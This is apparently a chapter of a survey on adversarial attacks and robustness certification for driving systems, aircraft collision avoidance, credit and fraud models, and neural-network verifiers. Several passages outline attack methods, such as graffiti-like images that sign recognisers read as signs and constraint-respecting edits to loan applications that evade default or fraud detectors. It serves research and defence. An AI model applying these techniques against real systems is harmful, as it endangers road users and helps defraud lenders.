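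*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an appearing attack called DiffSign. It generates images that look like logos or graffiti but that recognition systems classify as a particular traffic sign. Someone could wear such an image on a T-shirt or stick it on the back of a van. The attack transferred well to the sign-recognition systems in production cars from two leading brands. Because there is no original sign, a certificate for images of signs does not apply. A developer would need a patch certificate for images of the van without the logo. The test measured the recognition system's output, which does not establish how a car would respond.

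### Attacks on predicted paths

Self-driving cars also predict where other vehicles will go, which gives an attacker another target. A driver can cause a large error in the prediction by accelerating or steering slightly differently from usual. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested randomized smoothing as a defence in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*.

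The experiments used two trajectory predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, and two datasets. L-GAP contains driving-simulator data in which a car turns left across the path of an oncoming one. rounD contains real traffic at German roundabouts, and the attacker is a car trying to enter in front of another. The attack used projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter the attacker's past control inputs, such as its acceleration, so that the altered path remained physically possible. The path could change by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre, depending on the experiment.

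The smoothed predictor averages the predictions for 20 noisy copies of the attacker's past path. The team added the noise to either the positions or the controls. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths, with noise equivalent to 0.25 metres. The team added noise only when using the predictor, except in the row marked "also in training".

| Data and predictor | Noise added to | No attack | Attack, 0.25 m | Attack, 1 m |
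|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | nothing | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | nothing | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| L-GAP, ADAPT | controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | nothing | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| rounD, Trajectron++ | controls, also in training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
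| rounD, ADAPT | nothing | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| rounD, ADAPT | controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in all of these rows, but by very different amounts. For Trajectron++, it reduced the error by 2 to 4 centimetres on L-GAP and by several metres on rounD, where the error without an attack roughly tripled. According to the abstract, smoothing does not compromise accuracy without an attack, but no setting kept Trajectron++'s error on rounD below 0.30 metres in that case. With noise added to positions, smoothing lowers the average error for this model and dataset only if at least 6% of the vehicles carry out the 0.25-metre attack.

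A poor choice of noise can increase the error. When noise equivalent to 1 metre was added to the controls, but not during training, the error of Trajectron++ on rounD under the weakest attack rose from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. Schumann and colleagues do not specify whether the attack targeted the smoothed predictor or only the original one. If it targeted only the original, an adaptive attack could do more damage than the table shows.

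### What a certificate for a path guarantees

A certificate for a classifier can guarantee that the class label stays the same. A predicted path is a list of coordinates, and almost any change to the input moves it a little, so a certificate for a path has to specify a region and guarantee that the prediction stays inside it, usually with a stated probability. The size of the region matters as much as the probability, because a region that includes both lanes may be certain to contain the prediction but does not help determine whether a car should pull out.

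Schumann and colleagues did not compute such certificates. Averaging also creates a problem when a driver has two plausible choices. Suppose that, for a moment two seconds ahead, half of the predictions have a car still waiting at a junction and half have it 12 metres into its turn. The average puts it 6 metres into the turn, in the middle of the junction, where none of the predictions had it.

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, avoid this by averaging each kind of behaviour separately:

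1. They run the predictor on noisy copies of the input and sort the predicted paths into clusters, such as "wait" and "turn".
2. In each cluster, they discard the highest and lowest values of every coordinate and average the rest.
3. They choose one of the averages at random, with a probability equal to its cluster's share of the paths.

The method draws a box around most of each cluster and certifies a minimum probability that the final prediction is in one of the boxes, for every change to the input within an ℓ2 radius r. Discarding extreme values before averaging makes this easier to guarantee. For example, if a cluster has ten paths and the method drops the two highest and two lowest values of each coordinate, two paths outside the box cannot pull the average out of it.

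The certificate must also allow for an attacker who shifts paths from one cluster to another. If "turn" has a 60% share and r is a quarter of the noise level σ, its share after an attack is between Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.25) ≈ 50% and Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) + 0.25) ≈ 69%. The final probability is the worst case over the shares the attacker could produce.

In a test on 200 situations from L-GAP, the simulated car drove on if the predictor gave at least a 95% chance that the other driver would wait. With clustered smoothing, the car and the other driver both went in 2.5% of the situations, compared with 7.5% for plain averaging and 16.5% for averaging that discards extreme values but ignores clusters. The lower rate with clustered smoothing could partly come from extra caution, since a car that never moves would score 0%. A fair comparison would also count the safe gaps each version missed.

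According to the abstract, clustering also reduces the distance to the "groundtruth distribution" of paths by 27%. But the experiment compared each smoothed prediction with the original predictor's output on noisy inputs, not with what drivers did. The result therefore means that clustering preserves more of the original prediction, including any errors.

The proof assumes that the boundaries between clusters are the same at every point within the radius. A car receives only the altered input, so if its software forms new clusters around that input, the boundaries may move and the certificate may not apply. Figueiredo and colleagues state this assumption but leave to future work the case where boundaries vary with the input.

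### Collision avoidance with five inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Verification researchers have long used a set of 45 small networks developed for it, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, "no conflict" and four turns, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

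The earlier example of two aircraft flying straight at each other, 3,000 to 4,000 metres apart and each at 125 to 150 metres per second, can serve as a property to prove. Suppose the other aircraft's direction and heading may also vary by 3° either way. The network must never advise "no conflict" anywhere in this five-dimensional box. Testing it at every metre, tenth of a degree and tenth of a metre per second would take about 235 billion runs and still leave gaps. A verifier could proceed as follows, with invented numbers for the bounds:

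1. It restates the property. "No conflict" must not have the lowest score, so at every point at least one turn must score lower.
2. It computes a lower bound on the "no conflict" score minus the "turn left" score over the whole box. The bound is −0.2, which settles nothing, because the true minimum may be higher.
3. It splits the box at a distance of 3,500 metres. In the nearer half the bound is +0.1, so "turn left" always scores lower than "no conflict", and that half is finished.
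4. In the farther half the bound is still negative, so it splits that half by the direction of the other aircraft. If the aircraft is slightly to the right, "turn left" always scores lower than "no conflict". If it is slightly to the left, "turn right" does. This completes the proof.

If the verifier finds a point where "no conflict" has the lowest score, the engineer can examine that exact flight situation. Splitting the inputs is practical here because halving all five ranges gives only 32 boxes. Halving every input range for a colour image of 30 × 30 pixels would give 2²⁷⁰⁰ boxes.

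The standard benchmark has ten properties. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. When researchers first attempted them, some took days and others never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

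A counterexample shows that the network violates its specification, although how dangerous the violation is depends on the property. The verifiers established whether each property holds, so this benchmark leaves no gap between an upper and a lower bound, unlike most of the image results in the earlier sections.

### Traffic signs and worn parts

The outcome was very different for the competition's traffic-sign benchmark, which uses three networks that recognise 43 classes of German road signs. Most of their weights can only be +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy. The two networks that take larger images were about 96% and 95% accurate on German signs. Even without an attack, their accuracy on the classes they had learned fell to about 88% for Belgian signs and to between 81% and 84% for Chinese signs.

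The 45 verification problems cover three images for each of three networks, at five ℓ∞ radii from 1 to 15, presumably in grey levels out of 255. No tool proved robustness for any problem, even with 480 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 problems and left nine undecided. Because each image has only five radii, the 36 counterexamples must involve at least eight of the nine images.

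PyRAT matched α,β-CROWN on the aircraft networks but found only one counterexample on the sign networks. A likely reason is that the sign networks round many internal values to +1 or −1, which makes the gradient useless for a search, as in the earlier example of gradient masking. An evaluator who had only PyRAT's result might have believed that the sign networks were much harder to fool.

Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark that falls between the two. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from 400 to 800 sensor readings taken during flight. An airline could use the estimate to schedule repairs, and pilots could use it to monitor the aircraft. The properties are of three kinds:

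- **Robustness:** the estimate stays within limits when 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. For example, signs of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
- **If-then rules:** readings within given ranges lead to an estimate within a given range.

Seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. There are far more inputs than in ACAS Xu, but they are physical measurements, so an engineer can still specify which changes matter and what the output should be.

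Some researchers try to give cameras the same advantage by using a second network to generate the images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator takes the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces a camera image. Another network then estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats both networks as one with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The best tools proved eight of these properties, refuted twelve and left one undecided. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to rain at night if the generator never learned to produce such scenes.

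### From a component to a vehicle

A perfect result for one network does not show that the vehicle is safe, and an error in one network does not always cause harm. For example, a car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h might have a camera that takes 30 pictures a second and can resolve the sign from 60 metres away. The camera would take about 130 pictures of the sign before the car reached it. The software brakes when it detects a stop sign in at least six of the last ten pictures.

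If glare makes the network misclassify a single picture, the other nine outvote it and the car stops normally. A sticker can cause the same error in every picture until the car is 10 metres from the sign. The car needs about 16 metres to stop, so it enters the junction even if the network classifies every later picture correctly.

Accuracy per picture cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose the network misses the sign in 5% of pictures. If the errors are independent, the six-out-of-ten rule has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of failing at any given moment, and the next pictures usually correct the failure. If the errors all come from stickers on 5% of signs, the car drives past one stop sign in 20. Errors caused by an attacker are much more likely to follow the second pattern.

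A single wrong picture can still be dangerous if the software acts on it immediately. If an emergency brake responds to one false detection of a pedestrian on a motorway, a lorry close behind may hit the car. Waiting for more pictures prevents this but delays braking for real pedestrians. The software can also check signs against a map. If the map shows no stop sign on a motorway, the software can ignore a logo on the back of a van that it mistook for one, but it may also ignore a new temporary sign.

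Measures of prediction error have a similar weakness. The average displacement used to evaluate Trajectron++ and ADAPT counts errors along the road and errors to the side equally, although a one-metre error to the side can put another car's predicted position in the wrong lane and the same error along the road often makes no difference.

Proving every property of an aircraft network likewise does not show that the whole system is safe. The proof for the two approaching aircraft applies only if the inputs are accurate. If a sensor reports a distance of 4,500 metres when the true distance is 3,500, the input is outside the box the proof covers and the network may advise "no conflict". The property also concerns only one moment at a time, so a network that alternates between "turn left" and "turn right" satisfies it even though the aircraft may still collide.

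Figueiredo and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated four-rotor drone that could pass obstacles on either side. In one set of 100 flights, the drone crashed 36 times with the original controller. Smoothing without clusters often steered it straight at the obstacles because it averaged the left and right routes, and the drone crashed 41 times. With clustered smoothing, it crashed 10 times. The certificate covers only the controller's output at each step, so the evidence that the whole flight is safer comes from the simulation.

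## Credit scoring, fraud detection and other tabular data

Banks keep loan applications and payments in tables, where each column has its own type and meaning. Income is an amount of money, the number of open accounts is a whole number, and the term of a loan may be either 36 or 60 months. Applicants fill in some columns, while others come from a credit bureau or from calculations inside the bank that applicants never see. An attack designed for images treats all these columns like pixels, so it can produce records that no real applicant could submit.

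### An impossible loan

Suppose someone asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, and the bank's model correctly predicts a default. The monthly payment is also an input to the model, but nobody can choose it freely. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, give the formula that links it to the amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

payment = A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

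With r = 0.01 and t = 36, the payment is $332.14. An ordinary PGD attack moves every input a little in whichever direction lowers the predicted risk:

- It reduces the payment to $300 but leaves the amount and the interest rate alone.
- The table stores the term in two columns, with a 1 under "36 months" and a 0 under "60 months". The attack changes these to 0.9 and 0.1.
- The applicant has held 12 accounts, of which 11 are still open. The attack reduces the total to 10.

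The model may approve this application, but a simple check would reject it before it reached the model. The payment doesn't match the loan, the loan term combines two different terms, and the record lists more open accounts than the applicant has ever held in total.

A real applicant could ask for $9,000 instead. The bank's software would then calculate a payment of $298.93, and the record would be consistent. But a smaller loan may really be safer, so approving it may be correct. The usual definition of robustness assumes that no permitted change alters the correct answer, which is true of a lie about income but not of a request to borrow less. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* drops this assumption and counts any feasible, affordable change as an attack if it gets attackers the answer they want.

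### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, tested more than 200 neural networks against attacks that respect such constraints. Their benchmark, TabularBench, uses five datasets:

| Dataset | What the model should detect | Records | Features | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Lending Club loans that default | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| CTU | Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
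| URL | Phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| Malware | Malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| WiDS | Intensive-care patients who will die | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |

They trained five architectures on each dataset, with and without adversarial training. They also tried adding artificial rows to the training data, either from one of five generators or from Cutmix, which combines half the features of one row with half those of another row from the same class.

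The attack combines a version of PGD that penalises and repairs broken constraints with a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm breeds altered records and keeps those that best combine a wrong answer, a small change and few broken constraints. The benchmark counts the model's answer as correct if the attack finds no valid record within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 that fools the model.

The table shows the results on the loan data without artificial rows. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for adversarial training. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall in the paper's appendix.

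| Architecture | Bad loans rejected, no attack | Bad loans rejected, under attack | Good loans rejected, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 38% → 45% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 37% → 39% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 36% → 35% |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 36% → 6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 35% → 0% |

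#### What "accuracy" means here

The figures in the two middle columns are the model's recall, the share of bad loans that it rejects, although Simonetto and colleagues call them accuracy. They cover only loans that defaulted, since those applicants have a reason to cheat. About 80% of the loans in the dataset are good, so a program that approves everyone is 80% accurate but has a recall of zero. Rejecting everyone lowers accuracy to 20% but raises recall to 100%, which no attack can reduce.

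After adversarial training, TabNet approved practically everyone. With both adversarial training and added rows from a generator called GOGGLE, it rejected everyone and got a perfect score under attack. STG nearly stopped rejecting loans, which raised its ordinary accuracy from 64.6% to 78.8%.

TabTransformer's recall under attack rose from 7.9% to 70.3%. The improvement is mostly real, because its recall without an attack rose by only 4 points. But it rejects 45% of the borrowers who would have repaid. RLN stops slightly fewer bad loans under attack but rejects 39% of those borrowers, so a lender might prefer it.

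The results for artificial data have the same problem. Apart from the TabNet model that rejects everyone, the highest score under attack on the loan data is 81.2%, from an adversarially trained STG with rows from a generator called CTGAN, but that model rejects about 58% of good loans. Cutmix looks more useful, because it raised the adversarially trained VIME's score under attack from 10.4% to 52.9% while reducing the share of good loans rejected from 35% to 29%.

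Simonetto and colleagues also found that performance with and without an attack is closely correlated after adversarial training, with a coefficient of 0.76 on the loan data. Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, since a model that rejects more applicants tends to score higher on both.

### Attacks that ignore the constraints

An attack that ignored the constraints had no effect on the loan models Simonetto and colleagues tested. TabTransformer still rejected 69.5% of bad loans and STG 66.4%, probably because the altered applications were invalid and the benchmark counts invalid attacks as failures. An evaluator who saw only these results would choose TabTransformer, but under the attack that respects the constraints, it rejects only 7.9% of bad loans, while STG rejects 53.6%.

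FraudBench, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, separates two reasons an attack on financial data can fail: the record may be invalid, or the attacker may have no control over the fields that matter. The table gives the average number of predictions that each attack changed using a valid record. All the attacks targeted the same undefended neural network, with the same limit on the size of the change. IEEE-CIS is a dataset of online payments.

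| Attack | Loans | IEEE-CIS |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores constraints, with invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repairs certain constraints after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Also changes only fields the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

On the loan data, repairing the payment after every step of the attack shows that the network is vulnerable. If invalid records are only discarded afterwards, it looks almost immune. Also limiting the attack to the borrower's own fields increases the number of valid changes, because it stops the attack from breaking other rules without making it less successful. The total number of successful attacks was about 2,830 with or without this limit, but without it (second row) about 27% of them broke some other rule. On IEEE-CIS, the limit removes nearly all the successes, which suggests that the network relies mainly on fields a fraudster can't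 edit.

These counts include changes in both directions. Some of them probably turn a good loan into a predicted default, which no applicant would want.

#### Defences against fraud and default

Zeng and colleagues also measured how well each model ranks bad cases above good ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad cases, which is 0.20 for the loans. The attack in the last row reduced the undefended network's score on loans from 0.308 to 0.105. Ranking every bad loan as safer than every good one would score about 0.11, so the attack almost completely reversed the ranking.

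Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316 on loans, and from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS. Both results are higher than the undefended network's scores without an attack. Adversarial training may have improved the networks in general. However, the attack took only ten steps and the networks had trained on a version of it, so a stronger attack might do more damage. Clipping extreme input values did not help on loans and made results worse on IEEE-CIS.

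The results on a third dataset, of credit-card payments, are too uncertain to support a conclusion. Only 0.17% of these payments are fraudulent, and the team used a tenth of the data and set aside a fifth of that for testing, so each test set contained about ten frauds.

FraudBench also does not establish whether neural networks or decision trees resist valid attacks better. Gradient attacks don't work on trees, so the team compared the two using Square Attack, but only without constraints. Discarding the invalid records changed which model came first on two of the four datasets. But on IEEE-CIS, discarding them brought the neural network's score back to 0.432, compared with 0.433 without an attack, so the new ranking mostly reflects performance on unaltered payments.

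In their Lending Club experiments, Niewzwaag and colleagues trained models on one attack and tested them on others. Training on one gradient attack helped against other gradient attacks, but much less against salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts fields without using the gradient. A lender who tests a model only on the attack used in training will therefore overestimate its robustness. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results.

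### Are the malware models robust?

In TabularBench, every malware model kept a recall of 92% to 99% under attack, even without adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that these models are completely robust. But they describe the dataset as the hardest to attack, because it has 24,222 features and each constraint involves most of them. The benchmark counts failed and invalid attacks as correct answers, so the scores would look the same if the attack search had found no valid changes.

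The distance limit may also have ruled out the most useful changes. Many features record whether a program imports a particular library. If the benchmark scales every feature from 0 to 1, adding one import moves the record by 1, twice the limit of 0.5. The attack could not then add an unused import, which a malware author can do easily. Simonetto and colleagues also tried limits of 1 and 5, and scores at those limits are a better test.

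*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) shows how an evaluator can rule out a weak search as the reason a model appears robust. It tests ensembles of decision trees that detect network intrusions. Detection stayed above 99% under an attack that queried the models directly, but the attack tried only the two ends of each feature's permitted range and could have missed successful changes in between. The researchers therefore used a solver to search the whole perturbation set, which confirmed that the trees were robust within it. A similar check on the malware models would show whether the attack had missed valid changes, but not whether the limit of 0.5 was sensible.

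### Distance or cost

A distance over columns that mix numbers and categories is hard to interpret. Without scaling, one dollar of income counts as much as one extra bank account. If every column is scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 includes a change in income of half the dataset's range but excludes any change of loan term. Switching between two categories always counts as the same distance, whether the applicant changes their stated reason for borrowing or their employment status. Such a ball can be used as a stress test to compare models on one dataset, but its radius is a poor guide to what an applicant could do.

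Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, try to make distance more realistic by giving less weight to attacks beyond a threshold. The threshold is the sum of 2 for each categorical feature and the absolute median of each numerical feature. Switching a category adds 2 to the distance, so an attack can change every category in a record and still receive full weight. As they describe it, the method adds its penalty for invalid values only when the record is already beyond the threshold.

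"Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness" replaces the perturbation radius with a budget in dollars. The perturbation set contains every feasible record x′ that the attacker can produce from x at a cost c(x, x′) of at most ε. Changing a feature in one direction can cost more than changing it in the other, and the costs of separate changes add up. The attack chooses the change that moves the model's score most per dollar.

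A second version takes account of what the attacker stands to gain. If a successful fraud is worth g(x), the attacker goes ahead only when the profit reaches some minimum τ:

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

Suppose evading the detector requires a more convincing email address and device, at a total cost of $150, and the fraudster wants at least $100 in profit. A $200 payment would yield only $50, so the fraudster wouldn't attempt it, but a $2,000 payment would yield $1,850. A bank should therefore protect the larger payment against more expensive changes. The paper found that defences that treat all payments as equally important can make a model less robust against attackers who care about profit.

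The bank doesn't need to know criminals' exact costs. If the model is robust when the bank assumes a cost of $150, it is also robust against anyone who has to pay more. But if criminals' costs fall below $150, the claim of robustness no longer covers them.

Researchers have also used attackers' costs to make decision trees more robust. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) replaces categories with numerical representations designed to resist cheap changes, and trains ordinary tree models on them. With a $10 budget for the attacker, this raised the robust accuracy of LightGBM, a popular tree method, by 24% on IEEE-CIS. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) builds the cost of changing each feature into the training of the trees. Its best model for detecting spam on Twitter was 10.6 times as robust against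 an adaptive attacker. Both results were measured by running attacks, so neither guarantees robustness.

### Certificates for decision trees

Banks often detect fraud with boosted trees, which add together the outputs of a long series of small decision trees. Each tree splits the data on conditions such as "income above $40,000", so its output changes in steps and has no useful gradient. Developers can still train on attacked examples if they use an attack that needs no gradient. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), training on examples from Square Attack raised the robustness index of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, from 0.372 to 0.755 on phishing data, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. The test used the same attack as the training, so the improvement is probably overstated.

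The steps make a single tree easy to certify. A verifier lists every leaf, or end point, that an altered record could reach, and issues a certificate if all of them give the same answer. Several trees together are much harder. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, illustrate the difficulty with three trees that vote. One feature has the value 11, and the attacker can move it by 2 in either direction:

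1. The first tree gives the wrong answer if the value is 10 or less.
2. The second gives the wrong answer if the value is above 12.
3. The third changes its answer only at 17, which is out of reach.

An attacker can fool either of the first two trees but not both at once, because no value is both below 10 and above 12. At least two of the three trees are therefore always right. A verifier that checks each tree separately would miss this and count two wrong votes against one right vote. It has to check the trees together, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially, and the general problem is NP-complete.

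Calzavara and colleagues restrict the trees to make verification easier. If the attacker can move a feature by up to k, any two trees that split on that feature must use thresholds more than 2k apart. The attacker's change to a feature can then affect at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the verifier counts the trees that an attacker could fool and issues a certificate if they are a minority. The training method removes splits that break the rule, which lowers clean accuracy somewhat but allows verification in seconds. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees.

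Verifying unrestricted trees is still possible if there are not too many. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, growing exponentially with model size. Boosted trees were less robust than random forests, in which many independently trained trees vote, but seemed easier to verify.

#### Numbers and categories together

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, produced the first certificates that cover numerical and categorical features at once. A stump is a tree with a single question. Because each stump depends on one feature, a program can calculate exactly how random noise would affect the model's output:

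1. For each numerical feature, it computes the probability of every output that the stumps using that feature could give.
2. It combines the features one at a time, keeping track of the probability of every possible total.
3. For the categories, it adds no noise but assumes that the attacker makes the most damaging changes allowed.

The result is an exact vote share, so the certificate is free of sampling error and the number of samples does not limit its radius. The table shows the results on a credit dataset. Balanced certified accuracy gives good and bad borrowers equal weight.

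| Categories the attacker may change | No numerical change | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1.0 | ℓ2 radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% | 53.4% |
| One | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% | 34.7% |
| Two | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% | 13.0% |

A program that gives everyone the same answer has a balanced certified accuracy of 50% at any radius. The model scores well above this when the attacker can make only small changes to the numbers. If the attacker can change one of the seven categories, the model barely exceeds 50%, even with the numbers fixed. The method also treats features as independent, so its certificates cover many impossible applications. A method that accounted for the constraints between features might certify more real ones. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that certified methods often scale poorly to tables with many columns and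 mixed constraints.

#### When an answer should change

A lender wants some rejected applicants to be able to get approved later by making changes such as paying off a debt. Such a set of changes is called recourse. *CERBO* (2026) trains boosted trees so that a requested share of rejected applicants have recourse, and certifies the actions that would work. Its certifier can also audit tree models already in use. Recourse conflicts with robustness when the model can't distinguish an honest change from a false one. If a lower debt on the form leads to approval, an applicant can get approved by lying about the debt as well as by repaying it, unless the lender checks the figure with a credit bureau.

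## When a certificate is false

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the stated radius. The methods described earlier are sound in theory, except for smoothing, which has a small chance of error. In practice, a false certificate can result from a mistake in the theorem, a bug in the program, rounding errors, or a deployed model that differs from the verified one.

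False certificates are hard to notice. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the model on it once, but a certificate covers too many inputs to test. Refuting one usually means finding a counterexample that the verifier missed.

### A theorem that needs constant noise

The formula for randomised smoothing's radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), assumes that every point near the input gets noise of the same strength σ. The methods in three papers from 2020 and 2021 instead chose the best σ for each test image. An altered image could then get a different σ, and the formula would no longer apply. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) concluded that the resulting certificates were invalid. One of the three teams acknowledged the problem in a later version of its paper.

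The formula can fail badly, as in this example on CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 dimensions. Noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has an ℓ2 length close to 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 27.7, and with σ = 0.45 the length is close to 24.9. Suppose a network labels every picture within an ℓ2 distance of 26.3 from a certain photograph "dog" and every picture farther away "cat".

1. At the photograph itself, σ is 0.5, so more than 99.99% of the noisy copies get the answer "cat". With 100,000 copies, the usual formula certifies a radius of about 1.8.
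2. A picture at a distance of 0.1 gets σ = 0.45. More than 99.99% of its copies are now closer than 26.3, so the vote is "dog".

Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much weaker the noise can be at one point than at another before no certificate can cover both. If the winning class has 99.9% of the votes, the limit is 9.2% on MNIST, 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet. These limits apply even if the points are almost identical, and they become stricter as the distance grows.

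To get a valid certificate, they limit how fast the noise can change:

|ln σ(x₀) − ln σ(x₁)| ≤ r · ‖x₀ − x₁‖

At a distance R from x₀, the noise level must then lie between σ(x₀)e^(−rR) and σ(x₀)e^(rR). Súkeník and colleagues certify the largest R at which the answer is safe at both extremes. On CIFAR-10, staying within the 4.7% limit at a distance of 1 requires r to be below 0.048. They used 0.01 and 0.02 in their main comparison, so the noise could change by only 1% or 2% per unit of distance. Their method did better than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally worse at higher levels, and numerical problems kept them from using it on ImageNet. Dual randomised smoothing, described earlier, avoids the problem of varying noise by certifying that σ is constant throughout the ball.

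### Hidden counterexamples

A program can also implement a correct theorem wrongly. Such bugs are hard to find by testing, because for the hardest inputs nobody knows the right answer. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks with counterexamples that they knew about but that attacks could not find. They trained 26 small networks on random data, with 10 to 75 values per input and two classes. For each network they did the following:

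1. They drew 20 random inputs. For ten of these, they chose a point near a corner of the ℓ∞ perturbation set and gave it the wrong label.
2. They trained the network with a loss that had two parts. One part rewarded the wrong answer at the ten chosen points, and the other was adversarial training on all 20 inputs.
3. They attacked the result with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every case in which an attack succeeded.

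The two parts of the loss conflict, and ordinary adversarial training left no hidden counterexamples in the configurations tested. The method worked once training also included attacks from the previous 300 passes through the data and aimed for the wrong class to win by only a tiny margin. In one network with a radius of 0.5, the counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 from a correctly classified point. Of the 260 planted points, 206 survived the attacks, although one of the 26 networks had none left.

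Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these 206 inputs is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou:

| Verifier | False proofs | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10 of 206, depending on settings | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10 of 206, depending on settings | The same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Two transformers and one network with tanh units |
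| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | None, but it does not support the transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | None, but it does not support the transformers |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces each small square of values with its average. The library assumed that the squares never overlap, and computed wrong bounds without any warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Before that, an evaluator might have taken agreement between the two verifiers as independent confirmation, when both were repeating one mistake.

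No verifier gave a false proof for the networks built only from standard layers and ReLUs. However, SoundnessBench can miss smaller bugs. Zhou and colleagues added faults to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested the faulty verifiers on four of the networks. False proofs appeared only when the faults made the bounds at least 26% too narrow or skipped at least 38% of the new subproblems at each step.

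### A perfect score on transformers

Marabou also had problems with transformers earlier, at the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. The α,β-CROWN team had contributed a benchmark of image transformers, and no participant found a counterexample to any of its properties. Marabou reported all of them as proved. According to Zhou and colleagues, these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Marabou's developers suspect a bug in how it interacts with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, but the exact cause is unknown. On SoundnessBench, the same version of Marabou reported 19 of 20 false properties of transformers as proved.

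The 2023 benchmark is still part of the competition. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the benchmark's properties, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, and nothing in the results shows that ACT was wrong. But the 2023 results looked much the same at first, so ACT's proofs are worth checking independently.

### Scoring and errors at VNN-COMP 2026

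VNN-COMP awards ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, deducts 150 for a wrong answer, and gives zero for a timeout or "unknown". The scoring was the same a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. However, a tool with a negative total on a benchmark scores zero for it, which limits the penalty for wrong answers.

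When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. For some benchmarks the right answers are known in advance, and Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using them as the reference.

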